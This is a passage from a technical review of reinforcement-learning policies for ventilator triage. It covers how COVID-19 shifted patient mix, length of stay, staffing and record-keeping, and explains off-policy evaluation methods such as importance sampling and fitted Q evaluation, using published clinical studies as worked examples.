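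Treatment also changed within months. *Patient Characteristics and Clinical Course of COVID-19 Patients* describes how doctors at a hospital in northern Germany often gave hydroxychloroquine in the first weeks, before randomized trials found no benefit. They later adopted the steroid dexamethasone, after a trial showed it reduced deaths among patients who needed help with breathing. Records from March 2020 therefore describe care that hospitals had partly abandoned by the autumn. *Trends in Patient Characteristics and COVID-19 In-Hospital Mortality in the United States* found that mortality fell between March and November by more than changes in patients' age, chronic illness and severity could explain.

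Patients on ventilators shared little of this improvement. In *Improved outcomes over time for adult COVID-19 patients*, Yeates, Nahmias and colleagues (2021) examined 110,223 American patients with COVID-19 and respiratory failure. Overall mortality fell from 28.4% in March 2020 to 13.7% in August, but among patients on ventilators it varied between 42% and 50% with no clear trend. The largest change was in the share of patients on ventilators, which fell from 53.8% to 20.3%. If that share had stayed at its March level while death rates for patients with and without ventilators were those of August, overall mortality would have been 28.0%, almost the same as in March. The later patients may have been less ill, or doctors may have managed more of them without a ventilator.

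Doctors in Germany changed how they used ventilators during the pandemic. *Observational study of changes in utilization and outcomes in mechanical ventilation* (Karagiannidis, Hentschker et al., 2022) covered 17,023 COVID-19 patients who were ventilated either through a tube in the windpipe or non-invasively, usually through a face mask. The share who went straight to a tube fell from 75% in spring 2020 to 37% in the autumn and winter, because doctors tried a mask first more often. Median time on ventilation of either kind fell from 11.9 days to 7.3, but mortality rose slightly, from 51% to 54%.

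The shorter median does not prove that patients with a tube recovered faster, because by autumn many more patients only ever needed a mask, which they used for a median of 2.7 days. *Differences in Ventilation Management and Outcomes between the Two First Waves* gives better evidence because it covers only Dutch patients with a tube. Its second-wave patients were sicker on arrival than those in the first wave, but they spent less time on ventilators and had similar mortality.

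The German change also altered who would have competed for a ventilator in a shortage. Among patients who were given a tube, the share for whom a mask had already failed rose from 11% to 38%. Of the patients for whom a mask had failed, 66% died, compared with 54% of those who went straight to a tube. The death rate was 72% when the mask failed on the fifth day or later. The ventilator study's features do not include earlier mask treatment, so its network could not distinguish a patient who had just spent five days on a mask from one with the same vital signs who had not.

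*Trends in 28-Day Mortality of Critical Care Patients With Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Dennis, McGovern and colleagues, 2021) reports larger swings in mortality among all intensive-care patients in the United Kingdom, with or without a ventilator. Of those admitted in March 2020, 40.5% died within 28 days, compared with 22.5% in June and 30.6% in January 2021, when a new variant was dominant. A policy trained on the March patients would have overestimated the risk of death in June, and one trained on the June patients would have underestimated it in January. In the international registry behind *Dynamics of disease characteristics and clinical management of critically ill COVID-19 patients*, intensive-care mortality instead rose until June 2020 and then fell.

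### Longer stays and the queue for ventilators

The average number of ventilators needed equals the number of new patients per day multiplied by the average number of days each patient spends on one, a rule known as Little's law. In the ventilator study's simulator, 12 patients arrive each day. Patients in the dataset spend an average of 4.8 days on a ventilator, so the hospital needs 12 × 4.8 = 57.6 ventilators on average. If the average rose to 12 days, it would need 144 with the same number of arrivals.

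A hospital with 40 ventilators can take 40 / 4.8 = 8.3 new patients a day in ordinary conditions, when stays last 4.8 days, but only 40 / 12 = 3.3 when stays last 12 days. The share of patients it refuses rises from about three in ten to seven in ten.

An average of 12 days is plausible. The German patients averaged 17.4 days of ventilation in spring 2020, including time on a mask. If 57% of new patients needed that long and the rest still needed 4.8 days, the overall average would be 12. Among the German patients for whom mask ventilation failed on the fifth day or later, a quarter needed ventilation for 31 days or more. The ventilator study's 30-day limit would exclude these stays, even though they add heavily to a shortage.

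Longer stays can reverse the order in which patients should get a ventilator. Suppose patients E and F will both die without one. With a ventilator, E has a 70% chance of survival and needs it for 4 days, while F has an 80% chance and needs it for 12.

| Patient | Chance of survival | Days needed | Expected survivors per ventilator-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, as in the old records | 0.7 | 4 | 0.175 |
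| F | 0.8 | 12 | 0.067 |
| E, with the new disease | 0.7 | 12 | 0.058 |

In the 12 days that F needs, one machine could treat three patients like E in turn and save 2.1 of them on average. If the new disease means that E also needs 12 days, the machine would save an average of 0.7 lives with E and 0.8 with F, so F should go first. The same is true whenever E needs more than 10.5 days. E's chance of survival does not change, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy of survival predictions would miss the mistake of still putting E first.

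The right choice between two patients can change even when the patients don't, because it also depends on how the hospital could use the machine afterwards. Suppose G has a 30% chance of survival and needs the machine for 3 days, while H has an 80% chance and needs it for 10. Choosing G leaves the machine free for the other seven days. If later patients have a 75% chance of survival and need the machine for 4.8 days each, the hospital can expect to save another 7 × 0.75 / 4.8 = 1.1 lives in that time. Choosing G then saves 1.4 lives in total, compared with 0.8 for H. If later patients need the machine for 12 days each, the hospital can expect to save only 0.44 more lives in those seven days. The total for G falls to 0.74, so H should go first.

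A Q-network learns the value of a free machine from its training data and would keep using that value in a crisis. Extra arrivals make each free day on a machine worth more, because the hospital can choose patients with better prospects when more people are waiting, whereas longer stays make it worth less. Dutch intensive-care occupancy in the first wave was 1.83 times its 2019 level, according to *Characteristics and outcome of COVID-19 patients admitted to the ICU*. Since more arrivals and longer stays can both fill a unit, occupancy alone does not show whether the network's estimates are too high or too low.

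Predictions of long stays may also go out of date faster than predictions of death. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on one hospital's intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2019. Even without a pandemic, accuracy changed more for long stays and sepsis than for deaths or the start of ventilation. This matters for the ventilator policy, which gets most of its advantage from predicting short stays.

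### Staff under strain

Records from ordinary times show the effect of ventilators run by experienced teams. Israel did not have enough such teams at the peaks of the pandemic, so hospitals gave extra doctors and nurses a crash course in managing ventilators. Mendlovic and Mimouni (2024), in *Census-Dependent Mortality of Ventilated Patients With COVID-19 in Israel*, divided each day's COVID-19 deaths by the number of patients then on ventilators. The ratio was just over 5% when fewer than 50 people were on ventilators nationwide, and 15% or more when there were at least 200.

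The ratio is not a true death rate for patients on ventilators, so it is weaker evidence that hospital strain kills than it first appears. Israel recorded 5,577 COVID-19 deaths in the period, but only 2,245 were among the ventilated patients whose outcomes the researchers knew. The ratio could therefore have risen partly because more people died without a ventilator.

Other studies found that strain had a weaker effect on survival, or none. In the UK data, patients admitted to intensive care at the peak of the second wave had an 88% higher risk of death than those admitted in the summer, after adjustment for age, chronic illness and other factors. Adjusting for bed occupancy as well reduced this only to 71%. But occupancy does not measure staff exhaustion or absence, and Dennis and colleagues had no occupancy data for March 2020. Yeates and colleagues found no significant link between mortality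 and the share of American admissions who had COVID-19, but they had only six monthly figures. Strain probably reduces survival, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

A triage mistake can lose more lives under strain even if every patient's chance of survival on a ventilator falls by the same proportion. Patient C had an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and 60% without one, while D had 50% and zero. If strain cuts survival on a ventilator by a quarter and leaves other care unchanged, C's chance with a ventilator falls to 60%, so C gains nothing from it. D still gains 37.5 percentage points. A policy that counts every refusal as a death would still choose C, and the expected loss from that choice would rise from 0.3 lives to 0.375.

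If nurses are scarcer than ventilators, ventilating one more patient can also reduce the other patients' chances of survival. The ventilator study's simulator leaves this effect out, because each simulated patient follows their hospital record no matter how many others are on ventilators.

### Changed testing and record-keeping

A policy can fail even when the patients and their care stay the same, if staff change how they measure or record them. Until 12 July 2020, each Israeli hospital used its own criteria for mild, moderate and severe COVID-19. The health ministry then issued standard definitions, so a patient could change category without getting better or worse.

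A new disease can also mean adding a new input to the network. The ventilator study's features include a yes-or-no marker for COVID-19, which would be 0 for every patient in records from 2018 and 2019. Because the gradient for a weight attached directly to an input is proportional to that input, ordinary training on those records would leave the marker's weights at their arbitrary starting values. When the first COVID-19 patient arrived, the marker would become 1 and add an arbitrary amount to the network's calculation.

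More thorough charting can change a model's output too. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis and two other conditions at two German hospitals, then ran them on records from later years. At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share who had sepsis was about 1.7% in both years. The researchers think this was probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient. Records also grew at the other hospital, but alerts did not increase, so the effect of more thorough charting is hard to predict.

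Transfers between hospitals can also make the data misleading. In the Netherlands, transfers between intensive-care units reached 32.3% in the first wave. If a training program treated a transfer as the end of a ventilator stay, the network would learn that these patients needed a ventilator for only a few days. Karagiannidis and colleagues could link the records of transferred patients because they used insurance data, but a hospital with only its own records cannot do this.

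### New priorities

A hospital's priorities can also change during a crisis. Israel cancelled all elective surgery during its first peak to concentrate on COVID-19, then dropped the rule because the delays could harm other patients. American states revised their triage plans after the federal civil rights reviews. A Q-network would need a different reward to reflect decisions like these, but its existing Q-values are sums of the old reward. Staff cannot just add a new priority to those Q-values, because it would also affect the value of every later decision.

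A change in priorities is the easiest shift to correct for, because the old records still describe the patients accurately. Retraining all 85 of the ventilator study's networks for a new reward would take less than two days on one graphics processor. But retraining works only if the records contain the information the new priorities depend on. The ventilator study's features include neither pregnancy nor occupation, so no choice of reward would make its networks apply Idaho's tie-breaks for pregnant women and essential workers.

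### Sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals

In spring 2020, several of these changes at once affected the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the three weeks after.

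| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients triggering an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The cancellation of elective surgery explains part of the rise. If the cancellations had removed only patients who would never have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from additional alerts. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

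Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many may have been, since the patients still in hospital were sicker on average. By contrast, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no loss of accuracy and no surge in alerts during the pandemic at their two German hospitals. However, several of them worked for the company Dedalus, and they were testing their own models on past records rather than live patients.

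The 43% increase cannot be converted into a number of misallocated ventilators, because the sepsis model predicts and does not make decisions as a Q-network does. But it shows how quickly a model's output can change when its inputs do, even if nobody has altered the model. A hospital using a ventilator policy might not notice such a change. Michigan's nurses noticed a problem because the alerts multiplied, but a policy with 40 ventilators to allocate never selects more than 40 patients, however poor its choices are. Michigan could also switch off the alerts and keep treating sepsis, whereas a hospital that switches off a triage policy still needs another way to decide who gets the next ventilator.

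### How a policy changes the records that follow

If nobody acts on a prediction, its accuracy can be checked later, because the outcome is the same as it would have been without the prediction. A policy affects which outcomes occur. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the probability of a recorded history as a product, which in simplified form is

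P(history) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The terms marked p describe the patients and the hospital, and those marked π give the policy's probability of choosing each action. Crisis shift changes the p terms. Putting a new policy into use changes the π terms, which causes policy-induced shift. The records produced under that policy may then become training data for the next network.

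Suppose the network correctly learns that patients like E now need a ventilator for 12 days, and it assigns them none. A new treatment then cuts this to 5 days. The hospital's own records will not show the change, because no such patient gets a ventilator, so the network keeps assigning them none. If the network instead wrongly predicts 4 days, it assigns these patients ventilators, and their long stays are in the records within two weeks. A hospital that keeps retraining the network will therefore tend to correct predictions that are too optimistic about a group of patients, but not those that are too pessimistic.

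The gaps in the data grow as the shortage gets worse. With 12 arrivals a day, 40 ventilators and 12-day stays, the hospital refuses ventilators to almost nine patients a day and learns nothing about how they would have done on one.

Early records can also mislead about the patients who do get a ventilator. Richards-Belle, Orzechowska and colleagues (2020) warn in *Critical care outcomes, for the first 200 patients with confirmed COVID-19* that outcomes recorded early in a pandemic come disproportionately from short illnesses. Suppose half of patients need a ventilator for 4 days and half for 20. On the tenth day of the crisis, only patients in the 4-day group have finished using one. A network trained only on these completed cases would estimate an average of 4 days instead of 12, and might assign ventilators to the 20-day patients as if the machines would soon be free.

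This argument rests on how the records come about, not on measurements from a hospital that used a learned policy for triage.

### Written protocols face the same crisis

In fairness to learned policies, crisis shift also affects written protocols, most of which rely on the SOFA score. Robert Raschke and colleagues tested how well the score predicted death in the 675 patients on ventilators that Healio describes. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59 and age alone had 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

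In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison using data from before and during the pandemic to find out whether the problem was specific to COVID-19.

| Patients | AUC for SOFA | AUC for age |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2014–2015 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| In hospital with COVID-19, 2020 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| In intensive care with COVID-19, 2020 | 0.562 | 0.698 |

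SOFA was a better predictor than age before the pandemic, but age was better for COVID-19 patients. This agrees with the earlier simulation by Bhavani and colleagues, in which allocating care to the youngest first saved more COVID-19 patients than allocating it by SOFA. In contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 for SOFA at Henry Ford Hospital, but only 111 of its 320 patients had a breathing tube. The score may separate mild from severe cases well but be of little use for triage, where all the patients need a ventilator.

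SOFA's errors could have cost lives. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* applied rules adapted from New York's guideline to 205 patients who had gone on ventilators in the city in spring 2020. The rules would have withheld or withdrawn the ventilator from 117 of them, including 28 who in fact survived. NEJM Journal Watch describes a test of 32 other scores on 14,343 patients in and around Paris, in which none was highly accurate, including the 23 made for COVID-19.

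So a learned policy can still be the better choice in a crisis, provided its performance falls less than the alternative's. The ventilator network might cope better with some changes than a SOFA protocol because it uses age and chronic illness as well as the parts of the SOFA score. But it also depends on predicted length of stay, which a SOFA protocol ignores. Such a protocol misses the lives that could be saved in ordinary conditions by favoring patients with short stays, but changes in length of stay cannot distort its ranking. A lottery uses no medical information, so no new disease can make its ranking wrong. Written rules are also quicker to change. A committee can replace SOFA with age in an afternoon, whereas retraining a network for a new disease requires records of patients who have had it.

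### Which failures staff would notice

Staff would notice a surge in arrivals within hours and would know from the diagnoses that the patient mix had changed. They would also hear about new priorities, but someone would have to compare the new guidance with the reward weights to see that the policy was still following the old guidance.

Longer stays take several days to become apparent. Suppose a hospital has 40 ventilators, every stay lasts exactly the average, and new patients suddenly need 12 days instead of 4.8. Ventilators would come free at the usual rate for almost five days, as the earlier patients finished, and then none would come free for about a week. Real stays vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but by the time it was noticeable the policy would have filled the unit using the old estimates.

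Hospital staff under strain can't easily tell how much the strain is reducing survival. If more patients on ventilators die, the cause could be worse care, sicker patients or a new variant. Even with data on 49,862 patients, Dennis and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations.

Faulty inputs are harder to notice because the network still produces ordinary-looking estimates from them. Dennis and colleagues assumed that a patient had no chronic illness if none was recorded, a common approach in research. A policy built on the same assumption would overestimate the health of patients whose charts busy staff had left incomplete. Automatic monitoring can catch some of these changes, but a doctor looking at the final ranking probably would not.

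Mistaken refusals are the hardest failures to see. If the policy refuses a ventilator to someone who would have recovered in four days with one, that patient dies or goes elsewhere, and nobody sees the recovery that would have proved the estimate wrong. Staff can see the opposite mistake because a patient the policy wrongly favored occupies a ventilator for weeks.

A simple rule is easier for staff to question, but its failures are not always obvious either. Raschke's study covered patients who entered intensive care between March and August 2020, and its finding that age predicted their deaths better than SOFA appeared only in February 2021.

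## Estimating a policy's value before anyone uses it

Staff may not notice a policy's mistakes once it is in use, so a hospital needs to find them beforehand. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from records of decisions that followed a different policy. The result is an expected total reward, such as the share of patients who would survive.

A trained Q-network already estimates the value of its own policy, but the estimate is poor because the policy favors whatever actions the network overrates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies for stroke treatment in about 450 runs. The networks' own Q-values gave the policies an advantage over doctors 5 to 131 times as large as a separate evaluation did.

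Any separate evaluation needs records in which staff sometimes did what the new policy would do. The ventilator study's hospital records contain no cases of staff refusing a patient a ventilator, so the ventilator examples below assume a hospital that rationed ventilators and recorded each decision.

### Reweighting past patients

Suppose 100 patients with identical records needed a ventilator, and staff gave each patient one with probability 0.8. A new policy would give each patient one with probability 0.5.

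| | Patients | Survivors | Probability under staff | Probability under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated | 80 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Refused | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment would be more common under the new policy. The weight is the probability of the recorded decision under the new policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula for N patients with total rewards R:

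V = (1/N) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

The product Π runs over all the decisions in patient i's history, π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. With a reward of 1 for each survivor, the estimate is (0.625 × 60 + 2.5 × 8) / 100 = 57.5%. This is halfway between the 75% survival rate of ventilated patients and the 40% rate of those refused ventilation, as it should be for a policy that ventilates half of the patients.

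The formula is right on average if staff sometimes took every action the policy might take, there is no hidden confounding, and the behaviour policy is correct. Researchers usually have to estimate the behaviour policy, and Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that neural networks can estimate it badly on real medical data. Small errors grow quickly over a long history. If doctors chose an action 90% of the time and the model estimates 80%, the weight after 20 such decisions is more than ten times too large.

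Even with the correct probabilities, the estimate can be impossible. Suppose staff happened to refuse 25 of the 100 patients instead of 20, and everyone survived. The weights would add up to 109.4, so importance sampling would give a survival rate of 109%. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the recorded rewards, but it is biased in small samples. The bias shrinks as records accumulate.

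Gottesman and colleagues used both weighted and unweighted estimates to evaluate a learned policy for giving sepsis patients fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. The weighted estimates were more realistic, but one version ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only histories that match this policy come from patients who received neither treatment, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when they are less ill. A policy that refuses ventilators to many patients could look safe for the same reason, if most patients in the records who went without one had been too well to need it.

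### How much of the data is left

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so π is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. A single disagreement with the records therefore gives the whole history a weight of zero. If the policy agrees with each recorded decision with probability 0.9, the chance that it matches all 20 decisions in a history is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Each matching history gets a weight of 1/0.9²⁰ = 8.2 to make up for the histories that get zero weight, so a few patients have a large influence on the result. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) calls the underlying problem the "curse of horizon", meaning that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

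The *effective sample size* measures how much data remains:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 100 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. In the example with 80 ventilated and 20 refused patients, it is 64. For 1,000 histories of 20 decisions with 90% agreement, it is about 122.

Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting the patients with a weight above zero. Their test data contained 3,855 patients, but an average of only 25 matched the learned policy. Matching patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The same records can therefore provide much more usable data for some policies than for others, a point that *Guidelines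 for reinforcement learning in healthcare* also makes.

Researchers can keep more of the data by evaluating a slightly different policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common practice of giving the policy's chosen action a probability of 0.99 and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the others. With two possible actions, a 20-step history that differs from the policy at one step then has a weight of about 0.6 instead of zero, while a full match has a weight of 6.7. Other researchers cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds bias. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) includes a repeat analysis without the cap to show how much capping affects the results.

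A large effective sample size is still weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't reflect how much outcomes vary among the patients with the largest weights. *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Dutta, Liu and Tang, argues that researchers overinterpret effective sample size and should use confidence intervals instead.

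### Predicting outcomes instead of matching histories

*Fitted Q evaluation* trains a new network to estimate the Q-values of one fixed policy. The training resembles that of a deep Q-network, but the target uses the actions the policy would take instead of the highest estimate:

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible actions a′ in the next state. After training, the policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of the actions it would choose at the start of each patient's record. Every stored transition helps train the network, even if the rest of that patient's history does not match the policy.

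The method can repeat the mistake it is meant to find. In the earlier oxygen-mask example, an evaluation network trained on the same kind of records could easily associate masks with recovery, as the deep Q-network did, and seem to confirm the inflated value. The evaluation network also needs to be flexible enough to represent the policy's true Q-values, and nobody can check whether it is from the records alone.

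*Doubly robust estimation* starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

V = (1/N) Σ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ (Rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Q̂ is the model's prediction for the recorded action, and V̂ is its average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. Suppose the model correctly predicts 75% survival with a ventilator but predicts 60% without one, while the recorded rate is 40%. It then estimates 67.5% survival under the policy that ventilates half of patients. Survival among the 20 refused patients was 20 percentage points lower than predicted, and each has a weight of 2.5, so the correction is 20 × 2.5 × (−0.2) / 100, or −10 percentage points. Adding this to the estimate gives the right answer, 57.5%.

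If the weights are wrong but the model is right, the prediction errors average out to zero and the estimate is still correct. This is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. But if both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. If the records contain no refused patients, there is no data to correct the model's prediction of what happens to patients who are refused care.

For longer histories, a doubly robust estimator makes a correction at each step, using the product of the importance weights so far, so it can have both the noise of importance sampling and the bias of the model. In the sepsis test by Gottesman and colleagues, such an estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but the apparent advantage disappeared with an estimator that used no model. The model estimated the policy's value at about 70, even though a value of about 50 would already mean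 that nobody died, given a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 periods.

### Why shared ventilators make evaluation harder

An allocation policy's decisions have to match the recorded decisions for everyone who competes for the same machines, whereas a treatment policy only has to match one patient's history. If 12 new patients arrive each day and the policy agrees with the recorded decision for each one 90% of the time, all 12 decisions match on 0.9¹² = 28% of days. All 84 decisions in a week match in only about 1.4 weeks out of 10,000, or once every 134 years on average.

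These figures assume that disagreements are independent. In practice they would tend to cluster, because giving the last ventilator to a different patient means refusing the one staff chose. If disagreements always came in such pairs, 53% of days would match but still only 1.2% of weeks, which is less than one week a year.

Evaluating the decisions one patient at a time does not solve the problem. Suppose staff ventilated a patient on Monday whom the policy would have refused. Under the policy, an extra machine would be free on Tuesday, and someone whom staff refused that day might get it. But Tuesday's record shows only what staff did without that machine. From the first disagreement onward, the records describe different conditions from those the policy would have created.

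Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* that the problem affects even randomized trials. When a trial compares allocation policies, everyone in one arm shares a budget, so the arm provides only one independent result, rather than one per participant as in a drug trial. When importance sampling is applied to a series of such decisions, its variance can grow exponentially with the number of people as well as the number of steps.

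They look for participants who could have swapped arms without changing anyone's allocation. Swapping them creates imaginary trials whose results are already known, and averaging over these trials cut the error by up to about 70% in their experiments. The method assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own allocation. Its efficient version also requires a priority score that depends only on that person's record. A SOFA protocol meets that requirement, but the ventilator study's transformer does not, because its estimate for one patient changes with the other patients in the unit.

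The assumption about outcomes would fail if ventilating one more patient left nurses with less time for the others. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) studies cases where one person's treatment affects another's outcome. In its simulations, when the goal was to reach a set average outcome, a method that ignored these effects chose policies that missed it. Ignoring them did much less harm when the limit was a fixed budget.

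Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need whole weeks to match, but its network has to predict the value of a full unit of patients from whatever combinations occurred.

### Steroids for sepsis

Many clinical studies now evaluate their policies with these methods, though nearly always for treatments that patients do not compete for. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trains a policy with CQL to choose steroid doses, using the records of 3,070 patients in the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV. Each day, for up to seven days, the policy chose one of ten doses, from none to more than 400 mg. The reward at the end was 1 for survival and −1 for death.

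They evaluated the policy with fitted Q evaluation on a held-out fifth of the MIMIC-IV data and on 372 patients from a second database, eICU. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Database | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1.94 (1.91 to 1.96) | 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) |
| eICU | 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) | 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74) |

The policy's interval lies entirely above the clinicians' in both databases, but the values are impossible on the stated scale. In MIMIC-IV, 38.6% of the patients died, so the clinicians' value should be about 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23, and it could not exceed 1 even if everyone had lived. The researchers also tried a reward with small bonuses for lower SOFA scores and better blood sugar. A patient whose SOFA score fell from 6, the median, to 0 would gain only 0.15 from the SOFA bonus, far too little to explain an average of 1.84.

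The clinicians' estimated value is also lower in the eICU database than in the other one, even though a larger share of eICU patients survived (67.7%, compared with 61.4%). An unreported change of scale or an error in the evaluation network could explain these numbers. On the published scale, a gain of 0.10 would mean five fewer deaths per 100 patients, but the estimates are too unreliable to convert into deaths.

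The researchers also excluded everyone without a record of steroid treatment, so the data contain days without steroids but no patients who never received them. This makes the records a poor guide to withholding treatment, yet the policy gave steroids less often than clinicians did, particularly in eICU, where it treated 21.5% of patients on the first day compared with the clinicians' 46.5%. The researchers describe the policy as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective trials.

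### Diuretics for breathless patients

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents PROP-RL, a procedure designed to prevent overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. The researchers applied it to a policy that decided once a day whether to give a patient loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. Their data covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They developed the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and kept those from 2019 for the final test.

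A program first sorted patients' conditions into groups, used as the states. The researchers tried several ways of grouping them and compared policies across ten random splits of the development data. BCQ kept the policy away from rare actions, and a second method penalized uncertain ones. They then retrained the chosen policy on all the development data. In 36 of its 60 groups, the policy left the decision to clinicians because the choice seemed to make little difference. It matched the clinicians' majority choice in 22 groups and differed from it in two.

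Before judging the policy, Lee and colleagues used their method to estimate mortality under the clinicians' own decisions. The estimate was 6.2%, the same as the actual rate in the test data. The steroid study's values would have failed a check like this one. The researchers then evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling:

| | All test stays | Stays that reached the two disputed groups |
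|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Estimated mortality, clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality, policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.75) |

The effective samples are large because the policy rarely departs from what clinicians do. When the researchers removed the rule that left some decisions to clinicians, no policy had an effective sample as large as 10% of the validation data. When they kept that rule but used only one data split and one way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'.

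The benefit for patients overall is uncertain, since the interval just includes zero. The result for the disputed groups is stronger but harder to interpret. These patients tended to have mild kidney impairment, and clinicians gave diuretics to only about a third of them, possibly for reasons that the records do not show. Earlier treatment can also affect who reaches a disputed group, so the policy might have changed who was in the subgroup used to judge it.

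PROP-RL is a good example of how to check a treatment policy, but a triage policy learned from unrationed care could not stay as close to past practice as PROP-RL does.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

A 95% confidence interval allows for chance in which patients ended up in the data. If the statistical assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way from many similar samples would contain the true value about 95% of the time. More patients make the interval narrower but do not correct a biased method. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the researchers behind a well-known sepsis policy, acknowledges that weighted importance sampling can be biased and that the interval around its estimate can therefore be biased too.

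The interval also doesn't account for a poorly chosen reward. Rhee's stroke study shows how much the choice of reward can matter. It used CQL to choose among six drug strategies for 44,894 Korean patients and rewarded low disability after three months. With a penalty for early deterioration included, fitted Q evaluation estimated the policy's value at 0.0101 above the doctors', with an interval from 0.006 to 0.014. The result also passed a standard test of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it.

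Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. Sicker patients receive different treatment and end up more disabled, so the effect of the illness can look like an effect of the drugs. Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference from that prediction. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.007. For disability after one year, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The adjustment may have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain these drops.

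Importance sampling could not have settled the question because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee recommends at least 10%.

The choice of evaluation method can also change the conclusion. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on one sepsis dataset. The algorithms' ranking depended on the measure and on how the researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes beat trained ones. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends using several estimators but warns that they share assumptions, so their agreement cannot rule out a common error such as hidden confounding.

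### Choosing among policies and deciding whether to adopt one

Researchers usually train many candidate policies, with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths. They can train the candidates on one set of patients, then choose among them using off-policy evaluation on a second set. For this purpose, the estimates only have to rank the policies correctly.

Tang and Wiens tested methods for estimating a policy's value on 96 policies for treating simulated sepsis patients, where they could calculate each policy's true survival rate. They measured how well each method's ranking of the policies agreed with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

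| Evaluation method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a model learned from the data | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust estimation | 0.64 |
| The trained networks' own values | below 0.3 |

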